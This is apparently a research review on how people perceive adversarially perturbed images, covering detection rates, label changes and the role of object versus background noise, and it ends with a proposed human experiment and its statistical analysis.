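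The size of a perturbation under the ℓ2 norm doesn't determine whether people notice it. Quan asked 165 people to judge images one at a time, each either clean or attacked. One attack left a visible discolouration on a squirrel's neck, although its perturbation was less than half as large in ℓ2 norm as another attack's on the same photograph. Quan also measured how often people wrongly flagged clean images, and considered an attack well hidden if people flagged its images about as often as clean ones.

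### What detection rates say about identity and suspicion

All of these studies told people to look for tampering or differences, which makes them a hard test for the attacker, since most people who scroll past a photograph aren't looking for either. Fazlija and colleagues avoided an obvious comparison by having each person rate 106 images drawn at random, so a participant might never see both the clean and attacked versions of the same photograph. But participants still knew that some images had been modified and that failing the attention checks had consequences.

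Asking people to look for tampering could also distort the comparison between regions. In Rensink and colleagues' experiment, central items no longer had a significant advantage once people were given a word identifying what to watch. Someone looking for noise may also inspect a sky they would normally ignore. If people miss changes to backgrounds because they pay little attention to them, a study that asks people to search for tampering will underestimate how often they miss such changes. A better test would give people an ordinary task, such as writing a caption, and ask only afterwards whether anything had seemed odd.

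Another reason a high detection rate is weak evidence of suspicion is that people who know an image may be perturbed will read grain as tampering. Without that warning, the same people might attribute it to a cheap camera or heavy compression. A low rate is more informative, because if people looking for tampering can't tell attacked pictures from clean ones, casual viewers are unlikely to become suspicious.

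If people can't tell the attacked picture from the original side by side, a detection rate is enough to show that the object still looks the same. Otherwise, an experimenter has to ask people what they see.

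## Perturbations that change which object people report

Most attack papers assume that people would still give the altered picture its original label. In the few studies that asked people, results ranged from a two-point shift in a choice between two options to pictures for which about 90% of answers no longer gave the original label. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters used different perturbations and asked different questions.

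Suppose people have to say whether a photograph of an omelette looks more like a cat or a dog. If a perturbation raises the share of "cat" answers from 50% to 55%, it has biased their choice, but everyone still sees an omelette. The perturbation has changed the object they see only if they stop answering "omelette" when that answer is allowed. Leaving out the right answer makes an experiment very sensitive to small influences, but prevents it from showing whether people still recognise the object.

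### Brief glimpses and the flipped perturbation

Elsayed and colleagues had 38 people sort photographs into one of two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage) after seeing each for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so the researchers made each perturbation against ten networks at once, since one that fools many networks is more likely to fool a system it wasn't made against. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does, to stop the attack from relying on detail that people cannot see. Perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255 of its range, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

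Noise of that size could cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture. To control for this, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation has the same size and mix of values, but its pattern no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks outside the group of ten, the original attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

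The difference was modest for people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again and estimates that the attack caused between 4 and 9 percentage points more errors than the flipped perturbation. The number of people who did worse under the attack than under the flipped version was 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with the vegetables.

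The flip is an imperfect control for claims about regions because it moves the perturbation to a different part of the picture. If an attack smudges a cat's ears near the top, the flipped version smudges the carpet instead. People might then make fewer mistakes because the smudge no longer fits the picture, or because it no longer covers the cat. Veerabadran and colleagues raise a similar concern, that the attack may have hidden the parts people needed to tell the animals apart. When they repeated the cat-and-dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. Some of the original effect may therefore come from hiding those parts, although people still identified more than 86% of the attacked pictures correctly.

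Elsayed and colleagues also ran a version in which neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" with a budget of 40/255, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of classes, people chose the attack's target class more than half the time. The bias was significant among fast answers but not among slow ones. This is good evidence that the perturbation does more than degrade the image, since degradation alone should not make an aeroplane look more like a dog than like a cat. The result shows only a bias in choice, however, because nobody could answer "aeroplane".

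### Small perturbations and unlimited time

These results are limited evidence about ordinary viewing because participants only glimpsed the images and the perturbation budget was large. Veerabadran and colleagues ran three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, with no time limit and smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

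The experiments differed in what the two versions were:

- Both showed a cat, one perturbed to raise the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other to lower it.
- Both showed some other object. One had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- Both showed some other object, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people picked the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one.

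The cat-and-truck design is the most convincing because someone who always preferred the sharper or the noisier picture would pick the same one whichever question they were answering, so the preference would cancel out. The design's drawback is that people have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat, and they may interpret that question differently.

People favoured the version that the networks favoured by 3 to 5 points above chance in the first design and by 5 to 7 points in the other two. The bias grew with the budget, but it was already measurable at 2/255. At that budget, people in the cat-and-truck design made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. For a choice between two pictures, the usual conversion from the share of predicted choices $P$ to sensitivity is

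$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(P)$$

which gives about 0.07 for people and 1.48 for the network. The network was therefore about twenty times as sensitive to the perturbation as people were.

When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single perturbed images and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation size of 16/255. The perturbations biased people's comparisons without changing the object they saw, so the result is compatible with the assumption that small perturbations preserve the label. But it refutes the stronger belief that people are completely insensitive to them.

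### Guessing what the machine saw

A dispute between two groups of psychologists depends on the same distinction. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. Across eight experiments with about 1,800 people, most participants guessed better than chance. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network labels as a familiar object with high confidence, so they had no original object to preserve.

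Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how Zhou and Firestone had counted. In one experiment people saw 48 patterns and chose among 48 labels for each, so a person guessing at random would match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that measure 88% of people agreed. But a blindfolded person has a 37.2% chance of exactly one match and about a 26.4% chance of two or more, so a group of blindfolded people would score

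$$26.4\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 37.2\% \approx 45\%$$

In this experiment and a variant that asked "What is this?", none of the 335 participants matched the machine's answers on half or more of the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people matched the machine:

| Pictures | Labels or pictures to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
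|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns that look like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated views of 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

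They then showed how much the agreement depends on the other options. A network labelled one pattern, a bright orange curve, as a volcano. If the alternatives are random, "volcano" may be the only label that fits an orange curve. The researchers replaced them with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit about as well. Across ten such patterns, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with alternatives that also fit the pattern. Chance was 25%. For new static-like pictures that they generated, agreement was at chance.

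Zhou and Firestone are right that people's guesses are not random, but their critics are right that the agreement with the machine is weak and easy to remove. Zhou and Firestone also point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and this distinction matters more than the dispute for the question of identity. Their participants could report that an image resembled an object, but the task gave them no way to say that it didn't appear to be that object. The clearest example is the digit task, in which participants had to say which digit the machine had seen, with the original digit excluded from the options. Even then, they matched the machine only 16% of the time. The original study of those images had found that people kept reading the original digit.

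### Robust networks that steer people to another category

The perturbations described so far came almost entirely from networks with ordinary training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared these with perturbations from adversarially trained networks, which affected people far more. They recruited 119 people online and showed them one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards. Participants then chose one of nine labels (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect), which always included the original label.

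The main budget was an ℓ2 size of 30 on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly, that changes each value by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

of the brightness range, or about 20/255. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, so the altered picture stays much closer to its original than to another photograph.

At that budget, perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Perturbations from a network trained to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 3 made about 90% of answers differ from the original category. The networks had the same architecture and the perturbations had the same budget, so size alone cannot explain the difference. This makes the comparison a better control than flipping.

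The 90% figure doesn't show whether the perturbations made the pictures look like other animals or just made them unrecognisable. Someone who recognised nothing and picked one of the nine labels at random would miss the original category 89% of the time. A second experiment distinguishes between these possibilities. Gaziv and colleagues aimed each perturbation at a particular wrong category, and people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect.

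This is a much stronger effect than a biased choice, because people saw one picture at a time and could have given the original label, yet they named the same new animal in a majority of their answers. The short viewing time probably does not explain this, since the disruption in the first experiment was about the same at exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Participants had no "cannot tell" option, so some answers must be guesses, but guessing cannot produce 60% agreement on a category the researchers picked in advance.

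It is harder to tell whether people could still see the original animal. If an attack draws a bird next to a dog, someone who may give only one label might choose "bird" while still seeing the dog. Gaziv and colleagues also started from pure noise, and people still chose the intended category 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. A budget of 30 is evidently enough to draw an animal where there was none. When the researchers aimed for two categories at once, their impression from looking at examples was that the results combined features rather than showing separate animals side by side. They did not ask participants how many animals they saw.

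These results bear directly on the dual-perturbation attack, which in one version allowed ℓ2 changes of 20 or 30 in the background of pictures of the same size. Tong and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained classifiers, the kind whose perturbations affect people most. A budget of 30 is clearly no guarantee that people will report the same object when the perturbation may fall anywhere, so the case for the attack depends entirely on its being confined to the background. (The robust classifier in that version had trained at a budget of 2. In Gaziv and colleagues' study, a network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than one trained at 3.)

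Elsayed and colleagues thought that research with results like these would need a better source of true labels. They could call their own participants' answers errors because people with more time still gave the original label. If an attack also changed the answers of people with more time, researchers would have no human judgement to treat as correct.

Robust networks still respond to images differently from people. In the same study, a perturbation typically had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as much as a comparable network's. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers also predict people's choices poorly on pictures designed to make the classifiers disagree with each other.

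### Standard budgets and disputed labels

An ℓ2 size of 30 is large by the standards of robustness benchmarks. If people's answers also change at the usual, smaller budgets, that would affect every robust accuracy score, because the scores are calculated on the assumption that people's answers stay the same.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks change people's answers for some pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they studied how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with data, network size and computing power. Their best classifier reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record, but their projections suggested that some attacked pictures would be misclassified at any scale. When they showed people the attacked pictures that this classifier got wrong, people failed to classify many of them too. Bartoldson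 and colleagues call such pictures invalid and argue that attacks should have to produce pictures whose original label is still correct.

The classifier got about 26% of the attacked pictures wrong. If people also failed on, hypothetically, half of those, then 13% of the test set would count against the classifier even though people could not recover the label either, and the benchmark's effective ceiling would be 87%.

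The problem could look worse than it is for two reasons. Pictures that fool a strong classifier are probably harder than average even before the attack, so people's accuracy on them is weak evidence of their accuracy on attacked pictures in general. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, and people misread some of them even without an attack. Attributing an error to the perturbation therefore requires comparing it with people's answers to the clean version of the same picture.

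*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports something similar for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The paper defends a classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions of the same image. When attacks within the standard budget of 8/255 fooled this classifier, the researchers observed that the perturbations "not infrequently" also changed what people would see. They give no rate, so this is weaker evidence than Bartoldson and colleagues' test.

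Two differences could explain why Veerabadran and colleagues' participants rarely misnamed single pictures even at 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 budget. Their pictures were 256 pixels wide, which leaves far more detail to identify an object by, and the perturbations came from networks with ordinary training. Such networks rely on many patterns that people ignore, which an attacker can change without affecting people much. As a classifier comes to rely on the same features as people, an attack on it has to change those features. If that is right, stronger defences will make it less safe to assume that attacks preserve the label, even if the budget stays the same.

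### Pictures that only the network still recognises

An attack can also keep the classifier's answer the same while people no longer see the original object, as in the invariance-based examples. Ali Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, from July 2026, looks for large perturbations of this kind. It reverses the usual search by requiring the perturbation to be at least a certain size and the classifier to keep its correct answer.

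$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \varepsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad h(x') = y$$

On CIFAR-10, the attacked classifier stayed at 100% accuracy, with almost complete confidence, at every size tested. A second network, which had no part in making the perturbations, fell to 48.5% at the largest size. Borji uses the second network as a proxy for human recognition, because he had no large sample of people. He also ran a pilot with five people, who chose among the ten CIFAR-10 labels or answered "cannot tell". As a matched-noise control, he added random noise of exactly the same ℓ2 size to the same pictures. These are the accuracies:

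| Size of change (ℓ2) | Second network, attack | Second network, noise | People, attack | People, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

The second network was a poor proxy for these five people. At the largest size, it still recognised almost half of the attacked pictures, while people recognised 8%. Under random noise of size 5, the network did worse than people, recognising 20% of the pictures while they recognised 50%. The real gap between people and the attacked classifier may therefore be much larger than one would estimate from the 48.5%, although the estimates for people are rough. Each figure for attacked pictures is based on 12 to 23 judgements, and the clean baseline is based on 40. At size 5, the 95% interval for people's accuracy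 runs from 42% to 84%.

Random noise harmed the second network, the proxy for people, far more than the attack did. People did about equally badly with both, and the small differences were well within the margin of error. The pilot is therefore consistent with these perturbations being large enough to hide the object regardless of their structure. On such a small picture, a size of 5 amounts to about 23/255 per value, and a size of 16 to about 74/255.

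People mostly did not see a different object in these pictures. At the two largest sizes, they answered "cannot tell" 78% and 83% of the time. Without that option, they would have had to guess, spreading those answers over ten labels and making the results look too much like those of Gaziv and colleagues' first experiment.

### Where on the picture the effective changes fell

Elsayed, Veerabadran, Gaziv and Borji, each with colleagues, let the perturbation cover the whole image. None of them measured how much of its effect on people came from changes to the object and how much from changes to the background, so their papers contain only indirect evidence about which region matters.

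Elsayed and colleagues looked at their attacked pictures and saw that the perturbations broke up object edges, strengthened or created other edges, altered textures, and exploited dark areas, where a small change in pixel value can look larger. They stress that they designed no controlled experiment to test how the perturbations worked. An object's edge lies on the border between the object and its background, so even a careful count of such changes would not show which region mattered.

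Their design probably also gave changes near the centre more influence. The picture was 14.2 degrees wide and people looked at its middle, but the eye has high resolution only in roughly the central 5 degrees. The glimpse was too short for people to move their eyes, so fine changes near the border could have had almost no effect. Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle. Gaziv and colleagues showed pictures only about 6 degrees wide, so their participants could see changes almost anywhere in them.

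The way Elsayed and colleagues selected their photographs suggests that backgrounds can influence people's answers. They removed pet photographs with large green lawns or fields, because almost all of them showed dogs and they wanted to stop people from answering by overall colour. With 63 milliseconds and two possible answers, a participant could presumably do quite well by answering "dog" whenever the picture was green, and an attacker could exploit this by changing only the lawn. The bias would be real, but it would be weak evidence of what people see when they have time to look at the animal.

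Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to measuring the role of backgrounds. To check whether their results came from conspicuous changes, such as a texture painted into a plain sky, they scored each perturbation by how much it altered the picture's visible structure. They found no credible evidence that the conspicuous perturbations influenced people more. That makes it less likely that obvious patterns in smooth backgrounds explain the bias. But the score covers the whole picture, so a subtle change to a forest in the background could score the same as a subtle change to a bear.

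They also compared perturbations from two types of network. Those from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of a picture directly, contained more edges than those from convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. People who had to choose between the two tended to find the self-attention version more like the target class. The difference in edges predicted individual choices only weakly (correlation 0.16). The edge count again covered the whole picture, including the background.

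Borji's measurements also distinguish between kinds of structure, here texture and edges, rather than between regions of the image. By perturbation size 5, the texture of the attacked pictures no longer resembled that of the originals, while the match between their edges had fallen to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. People's accuracy was still 63% at that size. The surviving outlines may have helped them, but Borji did not test this on people.

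Zhou and Firestone's photographs with noise in one corner are the only images here in which the location of the perturbation was fixed in advance. The LaVAN attack can make a network call a subway train a milk can by changing about 2% of the picture's pixels, near the border and away from the main object. Participants saw 22 such photographs and chose between the network's wrong label and another wrong label, with example photographs of both. They chose the network's label 73.5% of the time on average, just below the 74.2% for abstract patterns when the alternative was a random label. LaVAN's creators had noticed that the noise sometimes looks like a tiny version of the target object, which would explain how people could pick out the network's label.

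A small change outside the object can therefore have a meaning that people can recognize. Most participants would presumably still have called the train a train, but "train" was not among the options. The experiment also included no photographs with the same noise on the train, so it cannot show whether moving the noise into the corner kept the train recognizable.

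## Comparing object and background changes with human observers

The perturbation studies did not separate the object from the background, but psychologists have studied for decades how changing a picture's background affects recognition. Although they mostly used blank surfaces, strange scenes and blur instead of adversarial noise, their results give a fair idea of when a background change is likely to be harmless.

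### Familiar, strange and missing backgrounds

In 2004, Davenport and Potter pasted objects into 28 photographs of places where those objects belong, such as a zebra on an African plain and a sofa in a living room. They then swapped the objects in pairs, which put the sofa on the plain. In each experiment, twelve people saw each picture once for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled mask, and typed what they had seen. *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) reprints the study.

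| Picture | Objects named correctly | Backgrounds named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a fitting place | 82% | 70% |
| Object in an unfitting place | 68% | 54% |
| Object or background shown alone | 91% | 68% |

People named prominent objects 14 points less accurately against an unfitting background than against a fitting one, but they were most accurate with no background at all. Davenport and Potter suggest that an isolated object may benefit from its clear contour.

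Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, found the same order with 40 people, 27 labels and pictures shown for 32 milliseconds. People did best with objects on a white background, then with objects in scenes where they belong, then with objects in scenes where they don't. The test statistic comparing the first two conditions is the largest possible for 38 people, so apparently everyone in the analysis did better with the white background. Seijdel and colleagues add that the background matters less to people when no mask follows the picture.

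Some psychologists have doubted that backgrounds affect the perception of objects. In older experiments, people read a word such as "sofa", glimpsed a scene and said whether it had contained one. As Davenport recounts, Hollingworth and Henderson objected that people say "yes" more readily when the scene is a living room, even if it has no sofa. The older analysis averaged the false alarms from fitting and unfitting scenes, which can produce an effect where none exists. If the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate 40% in fitting scenes, compared with 60% and 20% in unfitting ones, sensitivity (d′) is 1.10 in both. Using the average false-alarm rate of 30%, it is 1.37 for fitting scenes and 0.78 for unfitting ones.

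Free naming is less open to this objection because nobody suggests an answer. People shown a zebra in a living room could have guessed "sofa", but they did so only once in 168 trials. Davenport and Potter also subtracted a correct answer for each such guess. They could not rule out guesses based on a half-seen object, such as "zebra" for something striped on a plain. This matters less for the question of identity, which depends on the name people give, however they arrive at it.

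*Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* is one of the studies that replicated the finding that people name objects better in fitting scenes. But *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 people, who perceived objects less well in fitting scenes. They had to detect a change and tell objects apart. Neither task necessarily requires naming the object, which may explain the difference. An experiment on object identity should therefore ask people to name the objects.

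The background also includes other objects. Davenport (2007) found that people named an object more accurately when it appeared with another object from the same kind of place, whether or not the pair fitted the scene. So destroying a road sign in an image could make a nearby car slightly harder to name, even if the road stayed the same.

### When people need the background

Davenport and Potter's objects were conspicuous. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (*Putting visual object recognition in context*, 2019) varied object size from about 1 to 8 degrees of visual angle across 2,259 photographs and 55 categories. They ran ten online experiments with 80 people each. Participants saw a box marking where the object would be, then the picture, usually for 200 milliseconds, and then typed one word to name the object. An answer was correct if it matched a name that other people had given when shown the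 full picture with no time limit.

| Change to the surroundings | Result |
|---|---|
| Removed, 1-degree objects | accuracy fell from about 66% to 14% |
| Removed, 8-degree objects | accuracy fell from about 74% to 67% |
| Blurred by up to 8 pixels | no significant loss |
| Blurred by 32 pixels | about as bad as removal |
| Cut into 4 pieces and rearranged | no significant loss |
| Cut into 16 or 64 pieces and rearranged | lower accuracy |
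| Replaced by a meaningless texture with similar image statistics | slightly worse than removal |
| Replaced by an unfitting scene | worse than removal |

(The 66% and 74% follow from the ratios that Zhang and colleagues report.) With a 1-degree object, removing the surroundings lowered people's scores by about 50 points. The pictures were 1,280 pixels wide and the largest objects about 256 across, so even the largest filled only around 5% of the frame. Tong and colleagues' boxes covered around half of the picture, and people should need the background least for objects like theirs.

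*When Pigs Fly* (2021) likewise found that context helped more with small objects. Making an object two to four times larger lowered accuracy when the object became too big for its surroundings, even though the larger size should have made it easier to recognise. Recognition was worse when objects both defied gravity and appeared among things they don't usually appear with than when they were shown without context.

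How these results apply to adversarial noise depends on how much of the background people can still see. Noise of 40/255 leaves the broad shapes of a forest visible, so it may resemble mild blur, which did little harm. Noise strong enough to hide the forest would be more like the texture.

Without a mask, accuracy hardly changed between 50 and 200 milliseconds of viewing time in Zhang and colleagues' study. A mask made context less helpful at 50 and 100 milliseconds but not at 200, which suggests that using context requires some processing after the picture disappears. Seijdel and colleagues nevertheless found that a strange background can impair recognition when a picture is shown for 32 milliseconds and then masked. People with time to look can presumably separate a large object from almost any scene.

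The results on size suggest that blurred and partly hidden objects should behave like small ones, because they also provide little information of their own. Testing this would require removing the background from the same object when it is sharp, when it is blurred and when it is half covered.

### Clutter and camouflage

A background can also make an object hard to find or to separate from what lies behind it. Researchers who study medical images have measured this with lesions on backgrounds of increasing complexity. *It is hard to see a needle in a haystack* (2014) reports how many of the lesions two observers correctly identified:

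| Background complexity | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 80% |
| Medium | 77% | 71% |
| High | 26% | 34% |

In the follow-up, *On anthropomorphic decision making in a model observer* (2015), d′ fell from 3.11 on simple backgrounds to 0.64 on highly complex ones for one observer, and from 2.05 to 0.38 for the other. The observers did not have to search, because any lesion present was at the centre. Most of their errors were missed lesions rather than false reports. In at least one case, the lesion seemed to merge with a neighbouring structure, so the observer saw a slightly elongated shape instead of a separate lesion.

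Two observers is a very small sample, and a faint lesion is far easier to miss than a bear. But camouflage also works by making an object blend into its surroundings, and an attacker allowed to make large changes to the background could try to produce this effect by extending an animal's markings past its outline.

In *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, people and monkeys had to detect animals against noisy backgrounds and in real scenes. People detected 75% of the animals against noise and 68% in real scenes, but their false alarm rate was also higher against noise (17% compared with 13%). The d′ values are 1.63 for noise and 1.59 for real scenes, so animals were no harder to detect against noise than in an ordinary scene. However, detecting an animal is easier than naming its species, and the study had no images with the same noise on the animal instead.

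### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have added the same noise, or adversarial perturbations, to the object and the background separately and asked people to name the object, though a keyword search of arXiv and PubMed could have missed one. Seijdel and colleagues made pictures with noise on the object, the background or both, but tested only neural networks on them. Moayeri and colleagues matched the noise on the two regions by ℓ∞ norm and, in a repeat of the analysis, by ℓ2 norm, but tested only classifiers.

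Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested 231 people on pictures with clutter behind the object and, in other conditions, pictures with 40% or 80% of the object covered or deleted. This was a sensible way to compare people with networks on a range of difficult pictures, but it can't show which region tolerates more change, because the study did not match the two kinds of change in size.

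Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from people on the comparison central to Tong and colleagues' argument. They blurred either the object or its surroundings, using the same blur width. For objects of 2 and 4 degrees, people lost more accuracy when the object was blurred, even though this affected far fewer pixels.

This evidence is limited, though, because blurs of equal width don't remove equal amounts of information. A blur of 32 pixels can wipe out an object 64 pixels wide and still leave a large building behind it recognisable. The reported result also leaves out the smallest objects. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy was 49% in the experiment that blurred objects and 47% in the one that blurred surroundings, so the 1-degree objects may not have followed the pattern. Blur also only removes detail, while an adversarial perturbation can add the features of another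 animal.

### A design for the experiment

A direct test could start with 60 photographs, each with one clearly labelled object. The experimenter would perturb either the object or the background, at four budgets, with adversarial or random noise. If 320 people each see every photograph once, the numbers are:

$$60 \times 2 \times 4 \times 2 = 960 \text{ stimuli}$$

$$\frac{320 \times 60}{960} = 20 \text{ answers per stimulus}$$

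$$60 \times 20 = 1{,}200 \text{ answers per condition}$$

The clean photographs should be a seventeenth condition alongside the 16 here. That makes 1,020 pictures, and keeping 20 answers for each takes 340 people. The experimenter would prepare 17 lists and give each to 20 people. A bear photograph that appears in condition 1 on one list would appear in condition 2 on the next, and so on through all 17 conditions. Each person then sees three or four photographs in every condition and never sees the same bear twice, so nobody can recognise a noisy bear by remembering the clean version.

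Participants would have several seconds or unlimited time to look, because the claim is about ordinary viewing. They would type the name of the object or press "cannot tell", and the experimenter should keep the wrong answers as well as the correct ones. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which names count as correct. Davenport and Potter marked "animal" wrong for a zebra, which is right if the label is "zebra" but too strict if the question is whether people still see an animal.

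Drawing a box around the object, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments, would stop people from naming a tree when the question is about a bear. But it would also help them find a camouflaged bear, so the experiment would underestimate how much background changes can impair recognition. If each photograph has one prominent object, the experimenter can leave out the box and ask people to name the main object.

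People might also guess the object from an intact background. If noise hides a bear but the forest around it is clear, some people will type "bear" anyway, and object changes will look less harmful than they are. To check for this, a small extra group could see the photographs with the object painted grey. Photographs whose label this group often guesses should be excluded.

Each person would see ten unrelated clean pictures, included to catch inattentive participants. Fazlija and colleagues used six checks: three badly corrupted images and three images with written instructions to pick a particular answer. They excluded anyone who failed two.

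### Matching the sizes and the noise

The two regions should receive changes of equal size under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, which normally conflict. One set of stimuli can provide both comparisons if every object fills a fifth of the frame. At that share, using the same ℓ∞ budget in full gives the background twice the ℓ2 size of the object. Budgets that double at each step then line up:

| Comparison | Object budget | Background budget |
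|---|---|---|
| Equal ℓ∞ | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 8, 16, 32, 64 |
| Equal ℓ2 | 16, 32, 64 | 8, 16, 32 |

All budgets are out of 255. For objects of this size, the equal-ℓ∞ comparison is the harder test of the claim, because the equal-ℓ2 comparison puts twice as much noise per pixel on the object. If perturbing the object still has the larger effect at equal ℓ∞, the choice of norm doesn't explain the result.

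The budgets also have to cover the range where people fail to recognize objects. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found that moderate noise over the whole image affected people only slightly but sharply reduced the networks' accuracy. A pilot should confirm that people name nearly all objects at the lowest budget and fail on many at the highest.

The matched-noise control shows whether it matters that a perturbation is adversarial. Borji's Gaussian noise in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* has the same ℓ2 size as the perturbation, at least before clipping to the valid brightness range, but a different ℓ∞ size. If the perturbation changes every pixel value by 16, Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 size changes about a third of the values by more than 16, and a few by more than 60.

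Shuffling the perturbation's pixels within their region keeps all the norms the same, but it breaks any coarse pattern into fine grain, and people may find one of these more disruptive than the other. A stricter control would use a perturbation made for a different photograph, fitted to the same region and rescaled. With either control, the experimenter should measure the perturbation's size after clipping, since clipping reduces the change to very dark and very bright pixels.

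The perturbations should come from an adversarially trained classifier. Perturbations from ordinary networks barely affected people in Gaziv and colleagues' study, so if we used them, we might learn little more from the adversarial condition than from the random one.

### A steeper loss on the object

Tong and colleagues' argument predicts that accuracy falls faster with the budget when the change is on the object. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the budget depends on the region. One simple model for the answers to one type of noise is

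$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \beta_2\, b\, r + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{image}}$$

The logit of a probability $P$ is $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. The budget step $b$ is 0 for a clean photograph and 1 to 4 for the four budgets, and $r$ is 1 for object changes and 0 for background changes. The terms $u$ and $v$ account for some people being better at the task and some photographs being harder. There is no separate term for $r$ because the object and background conditions use the same clean photograph when $b = 0$.

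The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the extra change in the log-odds of a correct answer per step when the noise is on the object, so it should be negative if the claim is right. For example, if $\beta_0 = 3$, $\beta_1 = -0.1$ and $\beta_2 = -0.9$, people would name about 95% of clean pictures correctly. At the largest budget, they would name about 93% correctly with noise on the background and 27% with noise on the object.

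Comparing the two types of noise helps to explain a loss:

- If adversarial and shuffled noise on the object do equal harm, the noise is probably just hiding it.
- If adversarial noise in the background does more harm than shuffled noise, its pattern matters. Wrong answers that agree with one another would suggest that it has drawn something people recognise.
- If both kinds of background noise do equal harm, people may have needed the background, or lost the object's outline.

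A negative $\beta_2$ would support only the part of the claim that compares object changes with background changes. Suppose background noise lowered accuracy from 96% to 80% and object noise lowered it to 40%. The interaction would be very large, but the background noise would still have stopped one person in six from naming the object.

### Showing that a background change does no harm

Finding no significant difference between clean pictures and pictures with altered backgrounds does not establish that background changes leave the object people see unchanged, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. If 19 of 20 people name a clean picture correctly and 16 of 20 name the altered one correctly, accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. Fisher's exact test still gives a p-value of 0.34, and the data are compatible with both no loss and a serious one.

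Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the true difference lies outside a chosen margin. The experimenter sets this margin beforehand as the largest loss that would still count as negligible. Fazlija and colleagues use the standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST). For a margin of 5 points, one test has to reject a loss of 5 points or more, and the other a gain of 5 points or more. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −5 and 5.

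Suppose people name 96% of clean pictures and 94% of those with a background change, with 1,200 answers to each. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96\times0.04}{1200}+\frac{0.94\times0.06}{1200}} \approx 0.0089$$

or 0.89 points. The 90% interval for the loss runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the two conditions are equivalent within the margin. The difference is also statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. There is no contradiction, since the loss is probably real and also small.

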